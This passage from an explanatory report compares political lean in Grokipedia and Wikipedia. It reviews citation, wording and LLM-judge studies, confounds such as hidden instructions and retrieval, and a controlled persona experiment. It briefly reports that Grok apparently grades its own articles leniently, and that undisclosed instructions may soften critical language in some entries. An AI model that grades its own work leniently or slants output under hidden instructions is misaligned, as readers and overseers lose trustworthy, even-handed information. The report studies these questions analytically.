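The academic figures seem to contradict *What did Elon change?*, which found 19 academic domains among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and only two among Wikipedia's. Books probably explain part of the difference. About a tenth of the Wikipedia citations link to a book on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and others cite a book without a link. A count of academic domains leaves out these books, whereas Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the cited work itself. The samples also differ, since one study covers the whole site and the other covers famous subjects that scholars have written a lot about.

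A language model, Gemini Flash 3.6, sorted the citations into categories. A second model chose the same category for 81.8 percent of a test sample of 400 citations. Where the two models matched, the human coders nearly always chose that category too. Where the models differed, the human coders agreed with each other only 30 percent of the time, often because a source lay on the border between two categories. Such errors could confuse news with opinion, but they are unlikely to produce a gap as large as the one for academic sources.

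Mehdizadeh and colleagues also compared 69 Grokipedia articles from November 2025 with their new versions. The share of news sources had fallen by 3.6 percentage points and that of reference works had risen by 2.5, while the share of academic sources had barely changed. On a measure of how much two mixes of sources differ, the typical article had changed by 0.10 in ten months. The typical difference between a Grokipedia article and its Wikipedia counterpart was between 0.25 and 0.31, depending on the subject area. The kinds of source that Grokipedia cited at launch are therefore still a fair guide to those it cited later, despite xAI's rewrite in March. The comparison doesn't include political ratings, so the rightward shift of November 2025 may have grown or shrunk since.

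### From a slanted source to a slanted article

A citation count doesn't show why an article cites a source. An article on a conspiracy theory may cite InfoWars as evidence of who spread it, and a program will score that citation the same as one used to support a fact. Someone has to read the passage to tell the difference. Grokipedia's entry on the "Clinton body count", the theory that Bill and Hillary Clinton have had associates killed, names InfoWars in the text, so readers can see where the claims come from. But it describes the site's lists of deaths as drawing on public records and witness accounts, with no warning about the site's reliability. The low rating points to a real fault in this entry, but it wouldn't in an article that debunked the same lists.

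Ratings also apply to whole outlets, so a conservative columnist's piece in the New York Times gets the newspaper's rating. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found 584 citations of the opinion sections of six large American and British news sites, and a domain list would treat each of them as ordinary news from that outlet. Left-leaning newspapers also report facts that embarrass the left, so an article on a Democratic politician's corruption trial could cite only those newspapers and still portray the politician harshly.

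The lists are part of the dispute. Sanger wants Wikipedia to drop its own, and DiResta compares projects like Grokipedia to "a parallel league with your own rulebook". The ratings that Mohammadi and Yasseri used, like those in Yang and Colavizza's study of Wikipedia, depend on outlets' social-media audiences and on an American idea of left and right. A different list could move both encyclopedias' averages, but it would be less likely to reverse their order, because each outlet gets the same rating wherever it appears. The order could still reverse if the new list rated the outlets that Grok added or dropped differently.

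Some of Grokipedia's most doubtful sources would not appear on a list of news outlets. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations with Grok that users had shared on X. One is a source for the opening section of the entry on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. The user began by asking Grok, "Can you dig up some dirt on Guy Verhofstadt please?" A reader who follows the link can see how the request shaped the answer, but a rating of X as a whole would not capture this. By September 2026 Grokipedia was also citing itself. Mehdizadeh and colleagues examined 1,000 articles and found 269 such citations in 29 of them, including the entries on Iran and Israel.

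The citation studies are good evidence that Grok draws on different sources from Wikipedia's editors, and that its news sources were further to the right at launch. They are weaker evidence of how the articles themselves lean. Mehdizadeh and colleagues suggest checking whether the pairs of articles that differ in their sources also differ in their wording. So far, both kinds of study place Grokipedia to the right of Wikipedia, though the two studies of wording that Vlahos and colleagues review place both encyclopedias on the left.

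## Does Grokipedia's wording favour one side?

Grokipedia's wording is more favourable to the right than Wikipedia's, most clearly in articles about right-wing politicians. Four studies from 2026 point in that direction, although they use different samples and measurement methods. Their findings differ more on how Grokipedia treats the left. Their measurements are also less reliable than citation counts, because a program has to interpret each sentence rather than look up a domain in a list.

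### Six divisive issues

Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, compared the two encyclopedias' articles on six issues that divide Americans: abortion, legal cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. They collected the twelve articles in November and December 2025 and scored every sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right), using a classifier trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles. In tests, the classifier correctly identified about 81 percent of left-leaning articles and 89 percent of right-leaning ones.

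Grokipedia's average was further right than Wikipedia's on all six issues. If each average were equally likely to fall on either side of Wikipedia's, that would happen only once in 64 times, so the direction is fairly secure for issues of this kind. Most of the averages on both sites were in the left half of the scale, but Grokipedia's averages for cannabis and gun control were in the right half, at about 0.6.

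On abortion, gun control, immigration and climate change, Grokipedia's sentences fall more clearly into a left-leaning and a right-leaning cluster than Wikipedia's do, a difference the average scores don't show. Eibl and colleagues cite an estimate that web users read only about 18 percent of the words on a page, so they also checked which sentences came in the first 18 percent of each article. Left-leaning sentences were similarly prominent on both sites, but right-leaning ones tended to come higher up on Grokipedia, so a reader who stops early would see more of them there.

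One Grokipedia sentence reports that the Sandy Hook school shooting killed twenty children and six adults and led to new calls for federal action. The classifier labelled it left-leaning. A Wikipedia sentence reports a philosopher's argument that gun control may be morally wrong, and the classifier labelled it right-leaning. Neither sentence takes a side, so the scores depend on which facts and opinions an article includes at least as much as on how it words them. The scores can still reveal a lean, but in selection as well as in framing.

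This also weakens the finding that both encyclopedias lean left. The middle of the scale separates left-leaning newspapers from right-leaning ones, and an article that summarises climate science may resemble the left-leaning papers' coverage because those papers report more climate science. The finding that Grokipedia is to the right of Wikipedia is more reliable, since the same classifier scored both.

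### Praise and criticism of politicians

In their paper *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) measured how much praise and how much controversy articles contain. From the 5,000 most-viewed Wikipedia pages, they selected 395 that also existed on Grokipedia at its launch: 185 on American politics, 150 on geopolitics and 60 on conspiracy theories. They used only the opening section, which is often all that people read, and dropped 21 pages whose openings were too short. Gemma 3, a small language model from Google, labelled whether each sentence praised someone or something, and whether it focused on a dispute rather than just mentioning one. An opening with praise in three of its ten sentences scores 0.3 for praise.

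Pages with a lot of praise on one site tended to have a lot on the other. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.65 for geopolitics, 0.54 for conspiracy theories and 0.47 for American politics. The correlations for controversy were similar, and American politics was again the lowest, at 0.41. American politics also had the most notable outliers. Grokipedia's openings had more praise and less controversy on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Steve Bannon, and on Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term. Among the conspiracy pages, its openings on Rudy Giuliani, Laura Loomer and Alex Jones also had more praise.

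All of these people belong to the American right, but they are only examples, and Hadad and colleagues do not report an average for each party. The correlations can't replace those averages because they compare the order of the pages, not the amount of praise. If three Republicans score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on Wikipedia and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on Grokipedia, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, although Grokipedia has more praise for each of them. Hadad and colleagues conclude that the shifts are local, and their figures fit that conclusion but don't rule out a smaller shift across a whole party.

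The same study mapped supportive and hostile links between the people and organisations in the articles. A sentence in which Senator Mark Kelly credits Trump with a peace deal, for example, counts as a supportive link from Kelly to Trump. For more than three quarters of the prominent people and organisations, the balance of supportive and hostile links was nearly the same on both sites. Grok seems to have kept most of the events and relationships but changed the evaluative language around some.

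Vlahos and colleagues provide the averages missing here. They studied articles on 1,394 politicians who served in governments in 145 countries, only 75 of whom are American. They collected the articles on 26 March 2026, twelve days after xAI's apparent rewrite of the site. The Grokipedia articles averaged about 6,500 words, down from about 15,500 in version 0.1. Four models (Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral) rated the articles on a scale from −2 (against the politician) to +2 (in favour).

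Grokipedia's articles received non-neutral ratings 39 percent of the time, compared with 29.7 percent for Wikipedia's. In both encyclopedias, slanted wording favoured the politician more often than it disfavoured them, and this tendency was stronger in Grokipedia.

To find out which politicians benefit, Vlahos and colleagues gave each one their party's scores from V-Party, a database in which political scientists rate parties' positions. This way, the language models do not decide who counts as left or right. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how the rating changes when a party is one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) further in a given direction and its other positions are held constant. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

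| Party position | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Further right on the economy | +0.221* | −0.005 |
| More support for LGBT equality | −0.095* | +0.077* |
| More support for women's equality at work | −0.050* | +0.005 |
| More open to immigration | +0.026 | +0.036* |
| More committed to democratic norms | +0.119* | +0.038 |
| Less populist | −0.066* | −0.025 |
| More opposed to claims of cultural superiority | −0.047* | −0.024 |

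The economic estimate for Grokipedia is the largest in the table. For each standard deviation a party is further right on economics, its politicians' ratings rise by an average of 0.22 steps. Wikipedia shows no such pattern, but it does tilt towards politicians from socially liberal parties, by about a third as much. On LGBT equality the two encyclopedias tilt in opposite directions, which gives some support to each side's complaint about the other's encyclopedia.

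Grokipedia's articles are more favourable to politicians from parties that respect elections and opponents, and also to those from populist parties, if their other positions are equal, so its preferences are not simply right-wing.

Both encyclopedias cover the same politicians, so comparing their two articles on each one mostly rules out differences in the politicians' records as an explanation for favourable articles. The economic effect is just as large in this comparison, at 0.226 in Grokipedia's direction.

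### How far can language models judge neutrality?

The four models gave an article the same rating only 24 percent of the time. They matched more often on Wikipedia articles (34 percent) than on Grokipedia articles (14 percent). Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how strictly they rate. DeepSeek rated 87 percent of the articles neutral and Claude rated 25 percent neutral, so Claude must have rated as biased at least 62 percent of the articles that DeepSeek and Claude both assessed, while DeepSeek rated those same articles neutral. This gap alone limits exact agreement among the four models to 38 percent. The models rarely contradicted each other outright, and their ratings were within one step of each other in 88 percent of cases.

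DeepSeek's many neutral ratings may reflect the model more than the articles. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models sort 12,000 news articles, divided equally among those AllSides labels left, center and right. Guessing would get 33 percent right. An earlier version of DeepSeek got 37 percent, and an earlier version of Claude did best, with 48 percent. All the commercial models chose "center" too often. The AllSides labels are coarse, and judging a news article's politics is a different task from judging an encyclopedia's attitude to one person. Still, a model that rarely chooses anything but the middle label will miss much of the bias that exists.

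The size of the gap between the encyclopedias therefore depends on which models are in the panel. Without Claude, about 24 percent of ratings for Grokipedia and 18 percent for Wikipedia would be non-neutral, a gap of six points instead of nine. The order would stay the same, because all four models rated Grokipedia as more biased. The regressions also adjust for how readily each model rates text as non-neutral, so a model that does so often doesn't distort the comparison for that reason alone.

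The models themselves also lean politically. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in role-playing scenarios, and seven leaned left. Grok leaned slightly right on average, but not by a statistically significant amount. A more recent study by Convovo found stronger leans, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). It forced models to choose between candidates in the 2026 midterms, and OpenAI's GPT picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time.

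Khetan and Khetan also tested three models as judges of texts whose lean was known. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the left-leaning text scored 50 on average, the right-leaning one −62 and the balanced one 16. The models clearly told the texts apart, but either they misjudged the balanced text or it leaned left itself. With only one text of each kind, we can't tell which. Judges like these are more reliable for ranking two texts by lean than for deciding that one of them is neutral.

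A politician's party may also influence the rating directly. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), language models assessed Austrian political statements with and without party labels. They judged the statements more positive when the label named the Greens or the Social Democrats, and more negative when it named one of the two parties on the right. The models in the Grokipedia study always saw the politician's name. If they reacted similarly, they would have rated articles on right-wing politicians too low on both sites. Grokipedia's 0.221 would then be an underestimate, and some of Wikipedia's apparent tilt towards social liberals could come from the models.

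*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, shows how to test for this. Two judges rescored some of the responses with the countries' names hidden, and the scores hardly changed. Hiding identities would be harder in biographies, because offices and dates also identify the person.

Another objection is that the prompt defined neutrality in terms close to Wikipedia's own policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. To test this, Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles. The models gave the same label in 86 percent of cases and changed between favourable, neutral and unfavourable in only about 6 percent. Some of those changes may be chance, since each model had rated each article only once. The test is a good answer to the objection about the prompt, but it doesn't address the models' training on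 Wikipedia.

Grok, the model behind Grokipedia, rated 70 percent of the Wikipedia articles neutral and 66 percent of the Grokipedia ones, so it is hard to blame Wikipedia's better result on judges from rival companies. But the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings, which placed Grokipedia on average 11 percent further from neutral than Wikipedia, compared with between 34 and 60 percent for the other three models. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tests for self-grading bias by comparing a judge's marks for its own output with other judges' marks for the same texts. Here the comparison suggests that Grok rates its own articles leniently, although it may just be worse at telling the two encyclopedias apart.

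No human checked these ratings, which Vlahos and colleagues list as a limitation. A test on other material suggests what a check might find. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three models and three people rated the political lean of 100 chatbot answers, chosen from the set on which the models agreed least. The correlation between the two groups' averages was 0.63. Ratings of that quality are good enough to find a pattern across 1,394 politicians if the remaining errors are random, but not to show that a single article favours one side.

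### Which side the author seems to support

Koch and Posztos used a smaller, more specialised tool, the classifier for political texts from *Political DEBATE* (Burnham, Kahn and colleagues, 2024). It estimates the probability that a short claim is true, given a text. For example, if the text is a tweet by Trump joking that a freezing New York needs global warming, the right answer for the claim "Trump supports global warming" is "true".

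Koch and Posztos paired every sentence of a politician's biography with two claims, one that the author supports conservatives and one that the author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average probability of the conservative claim minus the average probability of the liberal one. The lean shift is the Grokipedia biography's lean minus the Wikipedia biography's, so a positive shift means the Grokipedia biography is further right.

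Their example is Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who in April 2019 signed a law banning abortion after a fetal heartbeat is detected. Wikipedia just reports the signing. Grokipedia's sentence gives the same facts but begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier's probability that the author supports conservatives is 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's.

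DeWine's whole biography has a lean of 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia. The shift of 0.126 equals the average for Republicans and is about what would result if one sentence in eight changed as completely as the one about the abortion law.

The study covers 1,614 Democrats and Republicans, from Andrew Jackson to the current Congress. Koch and Posztos had already compared the biographies of 1,162 of them in February 2026. Grokipedia's version was further right for 89 percent of the Republicans and 53 percent of the Democrats, whose average shift was only 0.001. The average shift across all 98,013 biographies that appear in both encyclopedias was 0.002, so the classifier is probably not mistaking Grok's usual style for conservatism.

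The second comparison dates from 8 November 2026, five days after the midterm elections. The average shifts for the same politicians were 0.125 and 0.000, almost the same as in February. The pattern therefore persisted after the March rewrite. Eibl et al. and Hadad et al. could not check this because they used articles from 2025.

The voting scores that Koch and Posztos used run from roughly −1 for the most liberal members of Congress to +1 for the most conservative. For each one-point increase in a member's score, the lean of their biography rises by 0.437 on Grokipedia, about twice the 0.210 on Wikipedia.

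The study also tested whether Musk's money made a difference. His political action committee, America PAC, spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 of the Republicans. Their biographies shifted right by 0.172 on average, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference of 0.016 could easily be due to chance. With such small groups, the study could have missed a modest extra shift, but it rules out one larger than 0.072, half the shift that other Republicans received. Grok also had not edited the supported candidates' articles more often during the campaign. The test compares Republicans only with other Republicans, so it doesn't show that Grokipedia treats the two parties alike.

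### Describing a position or taking a side

The jump in the score of the sentence about DeWine is hard to interpret because the classifier can't distinguish describing a position from taking a side. Part of the jump may come from the fact that DeWine has long opposed abortion. The term "pro-life", the movement's own name for itself, is a better reason to see a slant. The classifier gives one probability for the whole sentence, so its score doesn't separate the effect of the fact from the effect of the term.

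The mistake is understandable because Burnham and colleagues trained the classifier on texts that include tweets and newsletters from members of Congress, who usually take sides. Someone who calls a governor a longstanding pro-life advocate in such a newsletter is probably a supporter. Burnham and colleagues did train the classifier to separate two people's opinions in one text, and it did well on tweets that quote and answer other tweets. They also advise researchers to always check the results against some texts labelled by hand, but the Grokipedia study reports no such check.

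It does offer three others. One replaces the classifier with a fixed list of phrases typical of each party's speeches in Congress. Republican phrases are more frequent in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but not in its biographies of Democrats. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the classifier. The result is still ambiguous, since an article that describes a senator's tax policy in more detail will also contain more of the senator's phrases.

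Article length could also explain the difference, for the same reason, so the second check looks only at the third of pairs whose articles are closest in length. In those pairs, the lean still rises about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The remaining check is Wikipedia's slope, which roughly indicates how strongly the classifier reacts to mere descriptions. Grokipedia's slope is higher, but that could mean its articles endorse more or just that they contain more sentences about ideology for their length.

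### Favouring the right and stretching the spectrum

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia moves liberals' biographies to the left and conservatives' to the right, without favouring a party. Vlahos and colleagues conclude that it favours the economic right. Both conclusions can be true because the shifts to the left and right are uneven.

According to Koch and Posztos's fitted line, the shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia is 0.067 plus 0.227 times the politician's voting score. For five hypothetical politicians, this gives the following shifts.

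| Voting score | Shift in the biography's lean |
|---|---|
| −0.6 (very liberal) | 0.069 to the left |
| −0.3 | almost none |
| 0 | 0.067 to the right |
| +0.3 | 0.135 to the right |
| +0.6 (very conservative) | 0.203 to the right |

The two ends move apart, which is the stretch. But the conservative at +0.6 moves almost three times as far as the liberal at −0.6, and a politician in the middle also moves right. Across all five biographies, Grokipedia is further right on average. Whether to call this a lean or a stretch depends partly on where one puts the centre, because the stretch would be perfectly even around a centre of −0.3.

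In Grokipedia, Republicans' biographies also gain sentences that sound like their supporters, while Democrats' biographies gain about as many that sound like opponents as like supporters. In Republicans' biographies, the probability that the author supports conservatives rises by 0.129, and the probability that the author supports liberals barely changes. In Democrats' biographies, both rise, by 0.044 and 0.043. Koch and Posztos attribute the gap between the parties to the politicians' ideology, and the steeper slope does hold within each party. A Democratic politician who compares the two articles may still feel that Republicans were treated better.

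The two studies are harder to reconcile on the far left. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If so, left-wing politicians should also get kinder articles on Grokipedia, but the ratings by Vlahos and colleagues don't show this. In those ratings, Grokipedia's article is 0.165 points kinder than Wikipedia's for a politician with average views, and 0.39 points kinder for one whose party is a standard deviation further right on the economy. For a politician whose party is a standard deviation further left, Wikipedia's article is slightly kinder.

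The samples may explain this difference, since one consists of American politicians and the other almost entirely of foreign ones. The studies may also measure different things. If an article keeps calling a senator a democratic socialist and lists every plan to tax the rich, the classifier could rate it as left-wing and a judge could rate it as unfavourable. To find out, people would have to read the biographies of the most left-wing politicians on both sites and mark whether each sentence describes, endorses or attacks the politician's views.

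## Why can such comparisons not show what causes a lean?

If Grokipedia's article on a senator is further right than Wikipedia's, the cause could be Grok's training, xAI's instructions, the web pages Grok found, or even the article's length. The cause matters because xAI could remove a lean that comes from its instructions by rewriting them. A lean that comes from the training data would be harder to remove and would probably also appear in Grok's other writing.

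### Too many differences at once

A confound is something that differs between two compared texts along with the suspected cause, so that either could explain the result. Every comparison of the two encyclopedias has at least six:

- **Author.** Volunteers write Wikipedia, while Grok writes or rewrites Grokipedia.
- **Instructions.** Wikipedia's editors follow a published neutrality policy. xAI has not disclosed the instructions that Grok follows when it writes for Grokipedia.
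- **Sources.** Grok relies on what is available on the open web, as McGrady observes, while Wikipedia's editors can also use books and journals from a library.
- **Length.** Grokipedia's articles are much longer.
- **Subjects.** One encyclopedia may give a controversy its own article where the other covers it in a biography.
- **Editing.** Wikipedia's editors argue over changes in public, while Grok has usually decided on a suggestion within minutes.

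Researchers can control for some of these differences. Koch and Posztos, for example, repeated their comparison on the pairs of biographies closest in length, which they could do because some Grokipedia articles are about as long as Wikipedia's. But this method can't separate the effect of the author from the effect of the instructions, because Grok rewrote all its articles under xAI's instructions and no Wikipedia article was written under them. A larger sample wouldn't help, because even 98,013 pairs of biographies come from only two systems.

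Much of Grokipedia's text comes from Wikipedia, and Grok was probably also trained on Wikipedia, as the LSE Impact Blog (2025) points out. The gap between the two encyclopedias may therefore be smaller than the gap between Wikipedia and an encyclopedia that Grok wrote from scratch.

Comparing Grokipedia with its own earlier version keeps the author the same. Koch and Posztos found that Republicans' biographies were as far to the right of Wikipedia's after the rewrite of March 2026 as before it, even though Vlahos and colleagues found that articles on politicians had shrunk to less than half their launch length by then. These findings are some evidence that article length is not the main cause of the lean. They don't help with the other possible causes, because xAI hasn't said what it changed in March.

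### Where a lean can enter

In the example article on a minimum-wage law, a lean against the law could enter at any stage of generation, or before the first stage through the model's training or the company's instructions.

| Where the lean enters | How it could happen | What a reader would see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learned from more texts against minimum wages than for them | Job losses as the obvious main issue, whatever the sources |
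| Instructions | The company tells the model to distrust the mainstream press | Phrases such as "media narratives", here and in unrelated articles |
| Retrieval | The search returns mostly employers' groups | One-sided footnotes under text that summarises them faithfully |
| Outline | The plan has a section on lost jobs but none on higher pay | A lopsided table of contents, though each section is fair |
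| Writing | The model prefers one side's vocabulary | "Burdens employers" where "raises pay" would be as accurate |
| Choice of subjects | The law's leading critic gets an article and its sponsor doesn't | Almost nothing, except perhaps a missing link |
| Later edits | Users or the model add only bad news about the law | Recent events that all point the same way |

Someone who has only the finished article must infer the cause from the signs in the last column, and most of these signs have more than one possible cause. One-sided footnotes, for example, could come from the search engine's ranking, an instruction to distrust certain newspapers, a model whose training led it to search for "minimum wage job losses", or a user who added links later.

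Grokipedia's small share of academic sources could have more than one cause. When McGrady asked Grok how Grokipedia ranks sources on scientific topics, its answer gave low priority to sources that dismiss a subject as "pseudoscience" without evidence. If Grok applies that rule, it could be discarding scholarly criticism on purpose. But many journals are behind paywalls, so a model that searches the open web would miss some of the same criticism even without a political instruction.

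A lean can also spread from one stage to the next. If the outline has no section on higher pay, the model is less likely to search for studies of pay, and the finished article will have one-sided sources as well as one-sided headings. A researcher who examined only the sources would attribute the lean to the search, although it began in the outline.

### What outsiders know about Grokipedia's process

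Many of Grok's processes are still largely invisible, according to CJR, although Musk has said they should be open-source. Outsiders have had to infer them from the published pages.

One clue is how much of Wikipedia's wording remains in an AI-written article. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had a language model write from parametric memory about the subjects of the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles that also exist on Grokipedia. They then compared the model's articles and Grokipedia's with Wikipedia's. Their main measure compares how often each word occurs in two texts, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Scores run from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for texts that use the same words in the same proportions.

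They also had a model extract up to ten factual claims from each article and check them, first against Wikipedia and then against other websites. The true rate is the share of all claims that the evidence supports, and the false rate is the share it contradicts. The remaining claims can't be checked.

| | Written from memory | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.493 |
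| Overlap in three-word phrases | 0.026 | 0.079 |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.773 | 0.811 |
| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |
| True rate, checked against Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| False rate, checked against Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| True rate, checked against other websites | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| False rate, checked against other websites | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The two versions are about equally close to Wikipedia in meaning, as expected for articles on the same subjects. Grokipedia is much closer in wording, so Grok probably didn't write from memory alone. This evidence is not conclusive, because Grok is not one of LLMpedia's models and may have memorised more of Wikipedia than they have. Longer articles also have more chances to use the same rare words. But the overlap is consistent with Musk's account that Grok started from Wikipedia's articles.

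Saeed and Razniewski call this pattern the "retrieval trap": an article can stay close to Wikipedia's wording and still be less accurate than one written from memory. This is a good reason not to assume that a familiar text is reliable. It is weaker evidence that retrieval caused the errors because, as in the political comparisons, the two sets of articles differ in model, length and process. Grokipedia's articles are more than three times as long, so the ten claims taken from each may include more details that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

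On 24 February 2026, Saeed and Razniewski found a more direct clue, a published Grokipedia article that still contained traces of the model's tool calls. This is good evidence that Grok uses outside tools while writing at least some articles. They also found a politician merged with a basketball player, and a single article that blended three people named Martin Schmidt. These merged biographies are weaker evidence of retrieval, because a model could combine search results about people who share a name, but it could also confuse those people without searching.

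The Decoder, a technology news site, found the line "No, wait, avoid Wiki" in another article. It may be left over from an instruction not to use Wikipedia as a source. Such an instruction would change which sources Grok cites, but it is not itself political.

Grokipedia's edits are partly visible, and the Tow Center found that most of the suggested edits come from Grok itself. CJR adds that these suggestions seem to draw on trending topics and the day's news on X. If X's trending topics lean one way, Grokipedia's updates could lean the same way even if nobody at xAI wanted that.

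Readers can also influence the articles by persuading Grok. Savage (2026), in *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News*, describes a Wikipedia editor who had submitted over 100 suggestions to Grokipedia. She asked Grok to read a blog post in which he listed errors in an article, confirm that he was right and correct them. DiResta and Robertson report that the logs also include attempts to bias entries politically.

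When Grokipedia launched, PolitiFact noted that readers had no way to see which edits had been made. The site later had a public feed of edits, from which the Tow Center collected its data, but that feed stopped working between mid-January and early March 2026. Nobody outside xAI can therefore tell how much of an article's lean was in the first draft and how much came later.

### The same model outside Grokipedia

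One way to avoid the problem of different authors is to ask Grok about the same subject outside Grokipedia. The Decoder did this with Alternative for Germany (AfD), a party that Germany's domestic intelligence agency has described as far-right. The Grokipedia entry did not contain the words "racism", "racist" or "anti-Semitism", and instead mentioned "politically motivated classifications" and "media distortions". But when The Decoder asked Grok-4 directly about the party, the answers included all three words as well as "far-right", even when the prompt excluded Wikipedia as a source.

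Grok's training doesn't prevent it from using these words about the AfD, so training alone can't explain their absence. The Decoder's second prompt also makes it less likely that avoiding Wikipedia was enough to remove them.

The Decoder goes further and infers that a system-level prompt, a set of standing instructions sent with every request, was deliberately designed to soften the language. That is possible, but the test changed more than the instructions. A chatbot's answer to a question is a different kind of text from an encyclopedia entry. Grokipedia may have retrieved other documents, planned the entry around the party's own programme or changed it after publication. The Decoder may also have asked questions that invited criticism. It tested only one party and doesn't say how often it repeated its prompts, so we can't tell how much the answers varied by chance.

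An experimenter could improve the test by asking Grok many times for an encyclopedia entry on each of fifty parties and giving it the documents that Grokipedia cites. If the critical words still appeared, that would be evidence for hidden instructions over the documents as the explanation. But the experimenter would still be inferring the instructions by elimination.

### Switching off web search

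Convovo's study of the 2026 midterms allows a closer look at retrieval. The team, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok and GPT about each of 479 races three times, with web search on. Grok mostly picked Republicans, and GPT mostly picked Democrats. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, 林 (2026) counted 375 refusals among Grok's 1,437 answers in the published data.

The team then tested the models on 30 races without search. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), Grok declined to choose in 27 of them and picked the Democrat in the other three. GPT picked the Democrat in 24, a Republican in one, and declined in five. Parikh concludes that GPT's choice is already largely in its weights, while Grok's depends mainly on its search terms and sources. With search on, Grok cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 percent of its answers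 and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent.

The conclusion is fairly well supported for GPT, since it still preferred Democrats without any sources. Grok mostly stopped answering when search was removed, and its three answers are far too few to establish which way it leans from memory. Even if it chose between the parties by tossing a coin, all three answers would favor the same party a quarter of the time.

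Grok may also have refused because it lacked information. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that a model's training ends well before polling day, so anything current about a race has to come from the web. Convovo's larger test without search gave the models the candidates' names and parties, but Grok still refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Not knowing who was running can't explain those refusals, though not knowing what the candidates stood for might. The test changed both the access to search and the wording of the question, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

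Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 extra tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), which the researchers could neither read nor remove. If these tokens contain instructions about which sources to trust, the instructions and the search could produce the lean together. The following invented scores show how, with 0 as neutral and higher numbers further right.

| | Search off | Search on |
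|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions to distrust the mainstream press | 0 | 4 |

In this example, the lean appears only when the search is on and the second set of instructions is in place. A researcher who can only switch the search off sees the score fall from 4 to 0 and attributes the lean to the search, while one who can only change the instructions sees the same fall and attributes it to the instructions. Convovo could compare the two cells of one row, but without knowing which row it was in. A comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia shows only one cell.

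We also can't assume that Grok searches the same way for every task. Miyazaki and Thompson traced what five models read when voters asked about the 2026 Senate races, and found that Grok often read the New York Times. When told to pick a candidate, Grok may read voter guides that it would never open for an encyclopedia article on the same politician.

### Setting the suspected cause

Results are much clearer when only one thing changes, as in an experiment on ChatGPT. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American users asked the same questions in their own accounts just before the midterms, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, who didn't know which answers were which, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

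Repeating the questions matters because answers to the same question vary somewhat even when nothing has changed. Answers with and without memory differed by about 0.1 points on the scale beyond this ordinary variation. With memory on, answers also moved slightly towards the user's party. These effects are small and preliminary, but memory is a much more convincing cause here than any single cause in the Grokipedia comparisons, because the account, the model and the question stayed the same.

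The project still can't show which memories caused a lean. A Democrat's account may hold political opinions, an occupation, a home town and recipes, and the researchers chose none of them. To find out whether the opinions or the home town matter, they would have to write the memories themselves and vary them one at a time.

An encyclopedia's editorial stance poses the same problem. Outsiders can't remove instructions they can't see, and it would be circular to infer a conservative instruction from conservative articles and then use it to explain those articles. To learn how a stance affects articles, experimenters have to write the instructions themselves, then have the same model cover the same subjects under a different stance with everything else unchanged.

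## How does an experiment with controlled editorial personas work?

An editorial persona is a fixed instruction that gives the model a stance to write from, such as left-leaning, conservative or neutral. All the articles written under the same persona form a persona arm. If nothing else differs between the arms, any systematic difference between their articles comes from the persona.

Saeed and Razniewski ran an experiment with controlled editorial personas between January and March 2026 as part of LLMpedia. They published their prompts, articles and fact-checking verdicts, so anyone can read the instructions used to generate an article.

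### From one subject to a thousand articles

LLMpedia's models write from parametric memory, so no search engine can return different documents to different arms. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't measure how a persona would change a model's searches.

Each run begins with a root topic, such as ancient Babylon. For every subject, the model drafts six or seven section headings, one of which must connect the subject to the root topic. Its outline for the Babylonian king Hammurabi includes "The Code of Hammurabi" and "Role within Ancient Babylon". The model then writes the article under exactly these headings. It puts double brackets around names that could have their own articles, about 30 to 50 for a well-known subject and 8 to 15 for an obscure one.

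These linked names are the candidates for further articles. A program first removes differences in capitals and punctuation, so that "U.S." and "US" become one candidate. The model then rejects general terms such as "engineer", along with anything that has no direct factual connection to the root topic.

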